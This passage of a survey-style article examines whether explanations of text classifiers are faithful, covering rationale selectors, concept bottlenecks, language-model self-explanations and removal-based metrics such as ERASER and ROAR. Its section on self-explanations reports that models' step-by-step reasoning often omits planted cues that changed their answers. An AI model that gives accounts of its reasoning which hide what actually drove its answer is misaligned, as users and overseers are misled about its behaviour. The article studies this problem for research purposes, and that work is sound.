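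They also describe a failure that nobody could spot from the rationale, in which the selector uses one part of the text to decide the category and passes a different part to the predictor. Suppose the selector was trained in the month of the defective kettles and responds only to "kettle". If a message contains that word, the selector passes "broken" to the predictor when it can. If not, it passes something harmless. The rationale for our message is then "broken", which is real evidence of a complaint and would satisfy any annotator. But "Refund broken toaster" doesn't contain "kettle", so it would get a harmless rationale and the opposite category.

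### Attempts to stop the leak

Yu and colleagues added a third network, which predicts the category from the words that the selector leaves out. Training penalises the selector unless this network does clearly worse than the main predictor. If the selector uses the punctuation trick, it leaves out "refund" and "broken", so the third network predicts well and the selector is penalised. Selecting only "refund" is also penalised, because the third network can predict the category from "broken". The penalty therefore pushes the selector towards both words, which is the fuller explanation. Yu and colleagues proved that a selection meeting all their conditions minimises the combined loss, but training may not find it, and Liu and colleagues cite later evidence that methods of this kind sometimes fail.

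A second line of work changes what the predictor can learn. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues (2021) train the predictor on inputs with random parts missing before they train the selector. By then the predictor has been trained on full stops from both kinds of message, so it treats a lone full stop as uninformative. Jethani and colleagues also use such a predictor to check other people's selectors, a procedure they call EVAL-X. The drawback, as Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) note in *Hide&Seek*, is that the predictor must handle every possible subset of the input, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the input's length.

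The check can also pass explanations that don't show what the classifier used. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations built only from the predicted label and word statistics, by selecting the tokens in the text that are most typical of that label. With ten tokens per film review, the EVAL-X predictor recovered the label 83.7% of the time, high enough for the explanations to pass. Unlike a full stop, which fails the check, the word "broken" means something by itself, so it passes whether or not the classifier used it.

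Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training but replace unselected features with random values from the data instead of blanks, because a blank can itself be a signal. In their example, a café's profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. A selector can blank out the temperature only on warm days, and the predictor then learns that a blank means warm weather. The explanations for warm days omit temperature, although it matters every day. Random values leave no blank to recognise, and the researchers found no leakage in their experiments.

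Those experiments used numerical data, images and gene measurements. Ellinson and colleagues draw each replacement independently of the rest of the input, and they acknowledge that a predictor could still exploit replacements if it learned which combinations of values look unnatural. Text may be harder because BERT, which learned by filling in masked words, would start with much of that ability.

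Liu and colleagues, who worked on text directly, argue that the selector can create a spurious correlation even when the data contain none. For example, full stops are equally common in both categories, but the selector can link them to one category by picking them more often there. In one experiment, the selector was trained only to pick about 10% of each beer review, regardless of category. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real opinion.

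It is less clear that the experiment shows a selector creating a correlation. A selector that ignores the category cannot pass the answer to the predictor, and the 95% did not carry over to new reviews, so the predictor had probably memorised the fragments. The experiment does show that a predictor readily learns from meaningless tokens, and a selector trained alongside it could then reinforce this.

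Their remedy uses an attacker, a second selector that looks for tokens in a review that will make the predictor give the wrong category. For the shop, the attacker would pick the full stop from "Thanks, lovely kettle." and get the answer "complaint". Training then teaches the predictor to treat the attacker's tokens as uninformative, with equal scores for every category. These are the results with about 10% of tokens selected, where overlap is an F1 score against the words that annotators marked:

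| Task | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with attacker | Overlap, standard | Overlap, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 79.7 | 82.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer: aroma | 82.9 | 86.3 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer: palate | 84.7 | 86.6 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel: location | 97.5 | 97.5 | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: service | 97.5 | 97.0 | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 96.0 | 96.5 | 31.6 | 36.4 |

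Overlap measures plausibility, so it can't show whether the leak is gone. The attacker's success rate is more direct evidence. It was very high against the standard predictors and fell to around 50% after the new training. But the predictor had trained against that attacker, and a differently designed attacker might succeed more often.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the rationale in the hotel results. On service, overlap rose by almost 14 points while accuracy fell by half a point. Larger networks do not solve the problem either. When the selector and predictor shared an encoder and were trained with the attacker, overlap on beer appearance was 57.7 with a small recurrent network and 33.6 with BERT. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) is one of several attempts to address such failures in pretrained models.

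Jacovi and Goldberg propose a design in which the predictor first classifies the full text, a selector then picks words as evidence, and the predictor must reach the same result from those words alone. The selector can no longer make the decision, and the classifier loses no accuracy, but the rationale is again an explanation produced after the decision. For the kettle message, a rationale that included "refund" but omitted "broken" would still pass the final check.

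### How much accuracy the selection costs

Dai and Goebel compared BERT networks of three sizes on IMDb reviews, with ten training runs for each. The last column gives results for a smaller model that also learned to imitate the selections and predictions of a BERT Base teacher.

| Network | Full text | About 10% of tokens | About 10%, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.914 | 0.912 | – |
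| BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
| BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |

For the largest network, the drop in performance is smaller than the variation between runs. The smaller models trained with a teacher even outperform their full-text versions, but those versions had no teacher, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of having one.

Film reviews are an easy case, since a few words often show whether the reviewer liked the film. On images sorted into 20 categories, with about 15% of each image selected, accuracy fell from 0.947 to 0.830 for the largest network and from 0.903 to 0.645 for the smallest. Accuracy could plausibly drop more than it does on IMDb for a text task with many categories, or one where the evidence is spread over a long document.

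Dai and Goebel reject overlap with annotators as a measure of a rationale and instead use accuracy under a limit on length. But the selector that picks full stops would get a perfect score on their measure. They concede that selectors can learn such hidden signals and suggest that training them to imitate a teacher restricts this. That would work only if the teacher's selections contained no hidden signals, because the student would copy those too. A small loss of accuracy is therefore evidence in a method's favor only after someone has tested for hidden signals.

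### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first maps the input to high-level concepts and then combines those concepts into a classification (Li and Huai, 2026, *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*). For the shop, the concepts might be "asks for money back" and "reports a fault", each with a score from 0 to 1. The second step might label a message a complaint if the two scores add up to more than 0.5.

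This design is attractive because a person can correct the classifier's reasoning, which no heat-map allows. If the first step gives "no refund needed, lovely kettle" a score of 1 for "asks for money back", an employee can see the mistake, change the score to 0 and watch the category change.

The second step is simple enough to be its own explanation. But the first step is usually a neural network, and the name given to a concept may not match what the network detects. In the example just given, the score actually measures whether the text contains the word "refund". Jacovi and Goldberg discuss the same problem in networks assembled from named modules, which critics have called unfaithful when a module's behaviour does not match its name.

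Information can also leak through the scores. Return to the month of the defective kettles, when even a message like "about my kettle" was usually a complaint. Neither concept covers this. If both steps train together, the first step can raise both scores slightly whenever it finds "kettle":

| Message | Asks for money back | Reports a fault | Sum | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about my order | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | not a complaint |
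| about my kettle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | complaint |

A reader would take 0.3 to mean "probably not" for both concepts. The concept scores would pass a test, since all four are on the correct side of 0.5. But the category depends entirely on a word that isn't in the explanation.

Rounding the scores to yes or no before the second step prevents this leak, because 0.3 and 0.1 both become 0. "About my kettle" is then misclassified according to the shop's labels, and so is a complaint about late delivery, which fits neither concept. With a short list of concepts, a bottleneck that doesn't leak should lose some accuracy. If a bottleneck matches an unrestricted classifier's accuracy, either its list is very good or it is leaking. Rounding doesn't rule out all leakage, because ten yes-or-no concepts still allow 1,024 patterns, and joint training could give some of those patterns a meaning that the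 concepts' names don't suggest.

Longer lists of concepts need more labels, and Li and Huai note that labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of expert work. Researchers increasingly use large language models instead. The first step then learns to reproduce the language model's labels for concepts such as "reports a fault", including its mistakes. Li and Huai estimate how uncertain each of these labels is and account for that in training. This should limit the damage from bad labels, but the scores can still carry other information.

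*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) combines named variables with selected text. Three language models mark which sentences of a report are evidence for which variable, and a smaller model learns to find such sentences. A separate classifier then makes the prediction from either the selected sentences alone or those sentences together with the full report. Including the full report lets the classifier use anything the extraction missed, but it also lets the classifier ignore the selected sentences. The prediction is then no longer guaranteed to rest on them, and that guarantee was the reason for the design.

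## Language models explaining their own classifications

A large language model, which generates text one token at a time, can classify messages without training for that task. The user writes a prompt containing the message and an instruction, such as "Is this message a complaint? Answer yes or no", and the model generates the answer. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "yes", but many services return only the generated text.

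The same model can then explain its answer. Such a self-explanation is cheap and needs no access to the network. If the model has answered "yes" to "refund broken kettle", the user could ask for:

- a list of the words that mattered most, such as "refund, broken"
- a redacted copy, in which the model blanks out those words and leaves "kettle"
- a rewritten copy that would get the opposite answer, such as "lovely new kettle"
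- a reason in ordinary language, such as "the customer wants money back for a faulty product".

A user can also ask the model to reason step by step before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. The model then generates its answer from text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

### Why a self-explanation may not match the computation

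When a language model explains a classification it has already made, it generates text that is likely to follow the message it classified, its answer and the request for an explanation. Training makes it likely to produce the kind of text people write, and people explaining why a message is a complaint mention refunds and faults. The model could therefore list "refund" and "broken" even if a quirk of training had made its answer depend on the word "kettle". Nothing in the procedure checks the list against the computation that produced the answer.

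A language model's explanation may still match how it reached its classification. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that the same network produces the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on the computation behind the answer. They add that this may be unnecessary. A model that closely imitates people, both when it classifies and when it explains, will often give correct explanations without any knowledge of itself. But such explanations would fail where the model doesn't classify the way people do, and developers most need to find those cases.

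In 2023, Turpin and colleagues provided early evidence of a mismatch between models' explanations and what influences their answers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) describes how researchers in this line of work add a cue such as "I think the answer is (A)" to a question. The cue changes the model's answer, but the model's step-by-step reasoning often doesn't mention it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that such tests are becoming less useful because these cues change newer models' answers less often.

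### The self-consistency test

Madsen and colleagues proposed a test that needs only the model's written answers:

1. Ask the model to classify the text. The prompt warns that some words may be redacted and allows the answer "unknown".
2. Ask for an explanation. For a list, the prompt requests the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
3. Prepare the altered text. For a list, software blanks out the listed words. Otherwise, the model has already written the redacted or rewritten copy.
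4. Start a new session and give the model the altered text with the classification prompt from step 1.

A list or redaction passes if the model can no longer classify the text, and a rewritten text passes if it gets the requested category. The test uses a new session because, in the original one, the request for the opposite answer might itself lead the model to give that answer. The "unknown" option lets the test work without scores and suits models that tend not to choose a category when information is missing.

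Suppose a language model follows either the original rule, which responds to "refund" or "broken", or the rule from the month of the defective kettles, which responds only to "kettle". In the table, any change of category counts as a pass, as it does for Doi and colleagues.

| Explanation | Text in the new session | Model responds to "refund" or "broken" | Model responds to "kettle" |
|---|---|---|---|
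| List: refund | broken kettle | fail | fail |
| List: refund, broken | kettle | pass | fail |
| List: all three words | nothing left | pass | pass |
| Rewritten text | lovely new kettle | pass | fail |
| Rewritten text | lovely new toaster | pass | pass |

A pass shows only that the model gives one altered text a different answer. The model that responds to "kettle" passes with "Lovely new toaster", but a reader would probably conclude that removing the fault and the refund from the text changed the answer.

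A failure shows that the explanation was wrong about what this change would do. The explanation can still be partly right, as with "refund", which is enough by itself under the original rule. Madsen and colleagues note that a failure doesn't prove the model incapable of a faithful explanation, since another prompt might have produced one. They still consider such failures a serious problem, because ordinary users ask once and may believe the answer.

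The tests covered models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions and a task of judging whether one text follows from another. No kind of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. On film reviews, rewriting worked best for Llama 2, listing for Mistral and redaction for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model did well at rewriting only on the film reviews, and at listing only on two of the other tasks. Changing the wording of the prompts made little difference.

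These models are now old. Madsen and colleagues also discarded every text the model had misclassified, so the results exclude explanations of errors. They infer that blanks don't confuse the model from the similar results for lists and redactions, but both put the same marker in the text, which could have affected both in the same way. Blanking out an equal number of random words would be a better check.

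### Larger models are better at changing their own answers

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) applied the test for rewritten texts to ten models of different sizes. They asked each model to rewrite the text so that its own answer would be reversed, whether or not that answer was correct, so they didn't have to discard errors. The table shows the share of film reviews for which the rewritten text changed the model's answer. For the last column, the model first listed the words behind its answer and could then change only those words.

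| Model | Plain request | Same conversation as the first answer | Words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% |

On these reviews and a second task, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models explain themselves more faithfully. However, a good writer who had never seen the classifier could also turn a hostile review into a friendly one, and most classifiers would change their answer. The rising success rate may therefore reflect better writing as much as better self-knowledge. Testing whether another model's edits change the answer as often would help separate the two.

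Kalyvas and colleagues also say that listing the words first lowers faithfulness, but their full results are mixed. Compared with the plain request, listing first raised the success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in the other nine, including both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. Its more consistent effect was to concentrate the edits on words that human annotators had marked, which makes the explanations more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

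### Comparing self-explanations with other evidence

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four models from the Llama and Mistral families to pick out the words behind their answers. The models classified sentences from film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and checked English news articles for signs of forced labour. On the film sentences, the models at first returned about 80% of the tokens, while annotators had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore gave the models the number of tokens annotators had marked in each sentence as an upper limit.

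They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement. On the English film sentences, three of the models scored between 0.53 and 0.60 against the annotators, and the fourth scored 0.32 to 0.35. On the news articles, agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign of forced labour. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the model's output score backwards through the network, had almost no agreement with the annotators on the news articles and little or none on the film sentences.

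Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by masking the chosen words and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Masking the words chosen by the model, the attribution method and the annotators had similar effects overall. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations, since they are more plausible than the attributions and about equally faithful. But the test gives no sign that self-explanations reflect special information about how the models reached their answers, because the annotators' words did just as well and the annotators knew nothing about the models.

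The attribution method also ranked words in the prompt, such as those in the question or the definition of a category, above most words in the message being classified. A prompted classifier's input includes its instructions, so an explanation that names only words from the message leaves out part of what caused the classification.

Free-form reasons are harder to compare. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) used simple linear classifiers to find the words in each text that counted most for and against a category, then checked which of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasons. The study covered 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news items and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. DeepSeek's reasons mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the opposing ones when its answer was correct than when it was wrong.

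Patil states that this measures agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness. It is also a flawed measure of agreement because, according to the description of the experiments, a word counts as supporting if it favours the category chosen by the linear classifier. Suppose that classifier correctly labels a review positive, while DeepSeek labels it negative and cites "dull". Then "dull" counts as opposing evidence, although it supports DeepSeek's answer. Explanations that cite words that support the model's own answer would therefore tend to produce the reported pattern, whatever had led to that answer.

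Patil also removed words from the news items. Removing the supporting words most important to a linear classifier's predictions left DeepSeek's accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.75% compared with 84.7% for the complete items. Accuracy was 85.37% when random words were removed instead.

### Are removal tests unreliable for language models?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that results like this undermine tests that remove words. A language model may continue to predict a sentiment after every word expressing sentiment is removed, relying on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer because the text looks strange, give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer when a comma is removed. They conclude that existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations.

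Suppose a model labels a message to a shop "complaint" and lists "refund" and "broken" as the words that led to its answer. A tester blanks out both words, and the model still answers "complaint". The model might give that label to almost every message to a shop, in which case the two words had little influence and the test correctly rejects the explanation. But the model might instead infer the missing words, since two blanks before "kettle" could well describe a fault. The explanation might then be correct for the original answer, and the test would wrongly reject it.

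A tester can try to tell these cases apart. If the model classifies a fully blanked message as a complaint, the listed words probably mattered little. If the version with "my new kettle" changes the answer but the version with blanks doesn't, the blanks are probably distorting the result. Repeating each run would show how much the answers vary by chance. The objections are good reasons to distrust a single failure, but they don't show that removal tests are useless. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

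They would like researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people act, for example by presenting arguments that a doctor can weigh. But they say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so this approach still needs a test of faithfulness. They don't discuss the main alternative to removing words, which is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers.

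### Predicting the model's other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses this kind of test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The observer here is another language model, which predicts the tested model's answer to a related question with and without its explanation. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

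which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. On the seven variants of the kettle message, "refund or broken" has a gain of 1, "refund" a gain of 0 and "kettle" a gain of −1.

The researchers made the questions by turning records from seven collections into sentences, such as a description of a patient who may have heart disease. Related questions came from other records that differed in no more than two details, so the test did not need text with blanks or broken sentences. Across 7,000 pairs and five observers, every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

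For 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

Random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall. For one Qwen model, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, while the explanations achieved 36%.

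To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. For GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. So the models' own explanations contained some extra information, which counts against the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to the processes behind their answers. But around nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap. Most of the predictive value seems to come from criteria that different models share, and the gain might be much smaller for a model with an unusual rule, such as the one that responds only to "kettle".

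These results are reasonable evidence that self-explanations are more informative than their failures on removal tests suggest. The evidence is weaker for long texts, because a patient record has only a handful of details that could explain the answer, while a film review has hundreds of words and many ways to combine them. The gain also varies widely around the average, and was 43% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

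The benefit also depends on who makes the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. For 28 people predicting GPT-4's answers, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, too little to justify the rise in their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

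The form of the explanation can also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three models questions about passages from Wikipedia, and a language model predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
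|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence, from an attribution | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most important word, from an attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

This suggests that single words contain too little information to be useful, at least in question answering. But the advantage of reasoning before the answer may come partly from restating relevant parts of the passage. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, reasoning before the answer was no more helpful than an explanation written afterwards.

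### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Training a model to give faithful explanations requires examples, but nobody knows the true explanation of a large model's answer. Doi and colleagues therefore used approximations, which they call "pseudo-faithful" explanations. They blanked out one word at a time to find the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's own answer. They used that word as the correct response for a one-word list. Blanking it out gave an example of redaction, and replacing it with a word that suited another category gave an example of rewriting. Among 1,000 tweets, blanking out the chosen word changed the smaller model's answer in 34% of cases, compared with 12% for the words the model had listed itself. The method would work poorly on the kettle message, where removing any one word has no effect.

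They trained the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2. The table shows the share of the larger version's one-word explanations that passed the self-consistency test before and after training on the same task and style.

| Style | Sentiment of tweets | Whether one sentence follows from another | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 14% → 26% | 18% → 30% | 19% → 28% |
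| Redaction | 11% → 20% | 32% → 31% | 15% → 27% |
| Rewriting | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

Training on correct categories instead of explanations produced little or no improvement in most cases. Some of the benefit of training on explanations carried over to other styles of explanation. A model trained only to list words in tweets became better at redacting and rewriting them, although those tasks require quite different output. Transfer to new subjects was less reliable. Training on lists of words in tweets raised the pass rate for lists by 7 points on the sentence task and by 4 on news topics, but training on redaction or rewriting didn't help consistently.

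Most of the trained model's lists and redactions still failed. Some of the improvement might also have come from the model learning which words usually affect sentiment, such as "hate" or "not", without learning anything about itself. Doi and colleagues take the trained model's choice of different words for news than for tweets as a sign of a more general ability. But knowing which kinds of words matter in each type of text would produce the same result.

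Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, provide better evidence that training can teach a model about its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue were removed. The target responses described the model before training, and a penalty kept its other answers close to the original ones. Those answers still changed a little, so some training examples no longer described the model accurately.

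Where the model's old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with a hint, 82% for judgements of who was in the wrong in Reddit stories, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. If the model had only memorised the examples, its explanations should have matched the old behaviour instead. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues asked about one known cue at a time, though, which is easier than finding the important words in a review.

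Another approach is to reward explanations that draw on the same input words as the answer. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, computed attributions for the answer and the explanation, and trained two Llama models to prefer explanations whose attributions matched the answer's more closely. The match improved on new question-answering tasks, but improvements measured with one attribution method didn't carry over to another. A close match also doesn't make the explanation true, because a model could rely on the word "kettle" in producing both the answer and the explanation, yet write that the kettle was irrelevant.

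In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a much wider range of behaviour. An automated investigator looked for surprising responses to real users' prompts, edited the prompts and measured what changed. The models then learned to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. They improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on questions with planted hints, which had not been part of the training. Training them to write open-ended explanations had weaker, mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful than predictions about a given edit because they could name a cause that the user hadn't thought to test. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who already has an edit in mind can make it and see what happens.

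## Measuring faithfulness by removing words

Most published faithfulness scores come from one kind of test, which removes the words an explanation names and records how far the classifier's score falls. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gave this test the form that most later studies use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text collections in which people have marked the evidence for each label. It measures an explanation's agreement with those marks separately from its faithfulness.

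### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be the full text, r the rationale, and m the score of the category that the classifier chose for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For the kettle message, four possible rationales get these scores:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
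|---|---|---|
| refund | 0 | 0 |
| refund, broken | 0.8 | 0 |
| kettle | 0 | 0.8 |
| refund, broken, kettle | 0.8 | 0 |

An explanation that names only "refund" has perfect sufficiency but the worst comprehensiveness, because either "refund" or "broken" is enough without the other. Adding "broken" makes both scores perfect. Naming the whole message also gets perfect scores, even though the classifier ignores "kettle", so a fair comparison has to give every method the same number of words. When a method produces an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues keep as many of its top tokens as annotators marked on average in that dataset.

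They also average over several lengths, which avoids having to choose one. The result is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define it for a text of N words as

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [m(x) − m(x without its top i words)],

where i runs from 1 to N. If an attribution ranks the words of the kettle message in the order refund, broken, kettle, the falls are 0, 0.8 and 0.8, and comprehensiveness averages 0.53. For the order kettle, refund, broken, the falls are 0, 0 and 0.8, with an average of 0.27. The order refund, kettle, broken also gets 0.27, even though it starts with a word that the classifier uses, because removing "refund" has no effect until "broken" has gone too.

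Published averages often use different steps. ERASER removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and counts the untouched text as a sixth step with a fall of 0. Counting the untouched message in the kettle example would lower 0.53 to 0.40 and 0.27 to 0.20. Two papers may therefore report different figures for the same classifier and explanations.

The scores also need a reference point, so DeYoung and colleagues rank tokens at random. The table shows their average scores for two collections. In the second, e-SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

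| Ranking | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On e-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention preserved the score less well than keeping random words. LIME did best throughout, but it also works by deleting words. Edin and colleagues list the standing criticism that each removal test is a kind of attribution method, so it may partly measure how closely other methods resemble it.

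### Fragments the classifier has never seen

Like LIME, these tests run the classifier on fragments of text. This is a problem because the fragments are out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, so a fall in the score may come from the loss of evidence or from the classifier's unpredictable response to a strange input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be with photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform colour. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy, so most of the useful information remained. The effect may be smaller for text, because neighbouring pixels repeat each other far more than neighbouring words do.

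Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. For one trained classifier, they say, removing the words clearly caused the fall. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and it learned nothing about inputs of a kind it never saw. In their example, someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then tests it by replacing the word with the mask token. Every result depends on the score for a lone mask token, which was never in the training data, so that score depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting weights.

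The same could happen at the shop. Suppose two networks learn from the same complete messages, starting from different random weights, and both give "refund broken kettle" a score of 0.9. Neither was trained on one-word messages. If the first gives "kettle" 0.1 and the second gives it 0.9, the rationale "refund, broken" has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second, even if they treat every real message alike. This difference is real if faithfulness is defined by behaviour on all possible inputs, since the second network can do without both words, but knowing about it is of little use to a shop whose customers write in sentences.

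The size of the problem depends on how the tester removes words. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. Ordinary classifiers lost the least accuracy when the tester used the mask token or stopped the network from attending to the removed positions. With BERT on short film reviews, replacing embeddings with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than masking did.

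Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model and averaging the predictions was often the worst method, which is surprising because those texts should look the most natural. But accuracy may be a poor measure of how unnatural the texts are here, because a classifier should change its answer if the language model replaces "awful" with "great".

### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

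1. Compute an attribution for every text in the training and test sets.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its accuracy on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the results with those for masking random tokens.

Each new classifier is trained on masked texts, so such texts are no longer outside its training distribution. If accuracy falls faster than it does with random masking, the explanation method counts as faithful to some degree.

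This test can miss a faithful explanation when words are redundant. Suppose every complaint contains both "refund" and "broken", and the original classifier uses only "refund". A faithful method identifies "refund". After the tester masks it everywhere, the new classifier learns to use "broken" and is just as accurate, so the method appears to have found nothing important. In the recursive version of ROAR, Madsen and colleagues compute the attributions again for each new classifier. The method now identifies "broken", the tester masks that too, and accuracy falls.

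They tested attributions on BiLSTM networks, using the data sets from the 2019 dispute over attention, and on RoBERTa. The table shows the area between the random curve and the method's curve. A score of 100% would mean that the first removal lowered performance as much as masking every token does. A negative score means that the method did worse than random. SNLI is the data set from which e-SNLI was made.

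| Method | Film sentences, BiLSTM | Film sentences, RoBERTa | SNLI, BiLSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.7 | – | 36.5 | – |
| Gradient | 7.6 | 26.1 | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| Gradient times input | 28.0 | 18.6 | −10.7 | 41.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 | −13.9 | 56.7 |

Integrated gradients came first in three columns and last in the other, where attention was best. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is faithful in general, and that anyone using one should test it on their own task and model.

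ROAR takes a lot of computation because it needs an attribution for every text and a newly trained classifier at every step. Madsen and colleagues consider it infeasible for slow methods such as SHAP. ROAR also doesn't evaluate the original classifier, since every step after the first uses a different network. For this reason, they describe the result as a measurement of the architecture.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That inference can fail when the original model was trained on different data from the data used in the test. Suppose a classifier was trained on messages from the month of the defective kettles and responds only to "kettle". The tester then runs ROAR on messages from a later month, in which "refund" and "broken" are good evidence of a complaint. Classifiers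 retrained without those two words are less accurate, so an explanation that names them would pass, even though the original classifier ignores them.

Masking can also leak the label. Suppose a method masks "refund" in complaints, where it supports the label, but not in messages such as "no refund needed". In the altered data, "refund" appears only in messages that aren't complaints, and the new classifier can learn to use this. Madsen and colleagues say that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the measure. Blur is a property of image heat-maps, so it isn't clear how far the finding applies to text.

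### Training the classifier on masked text

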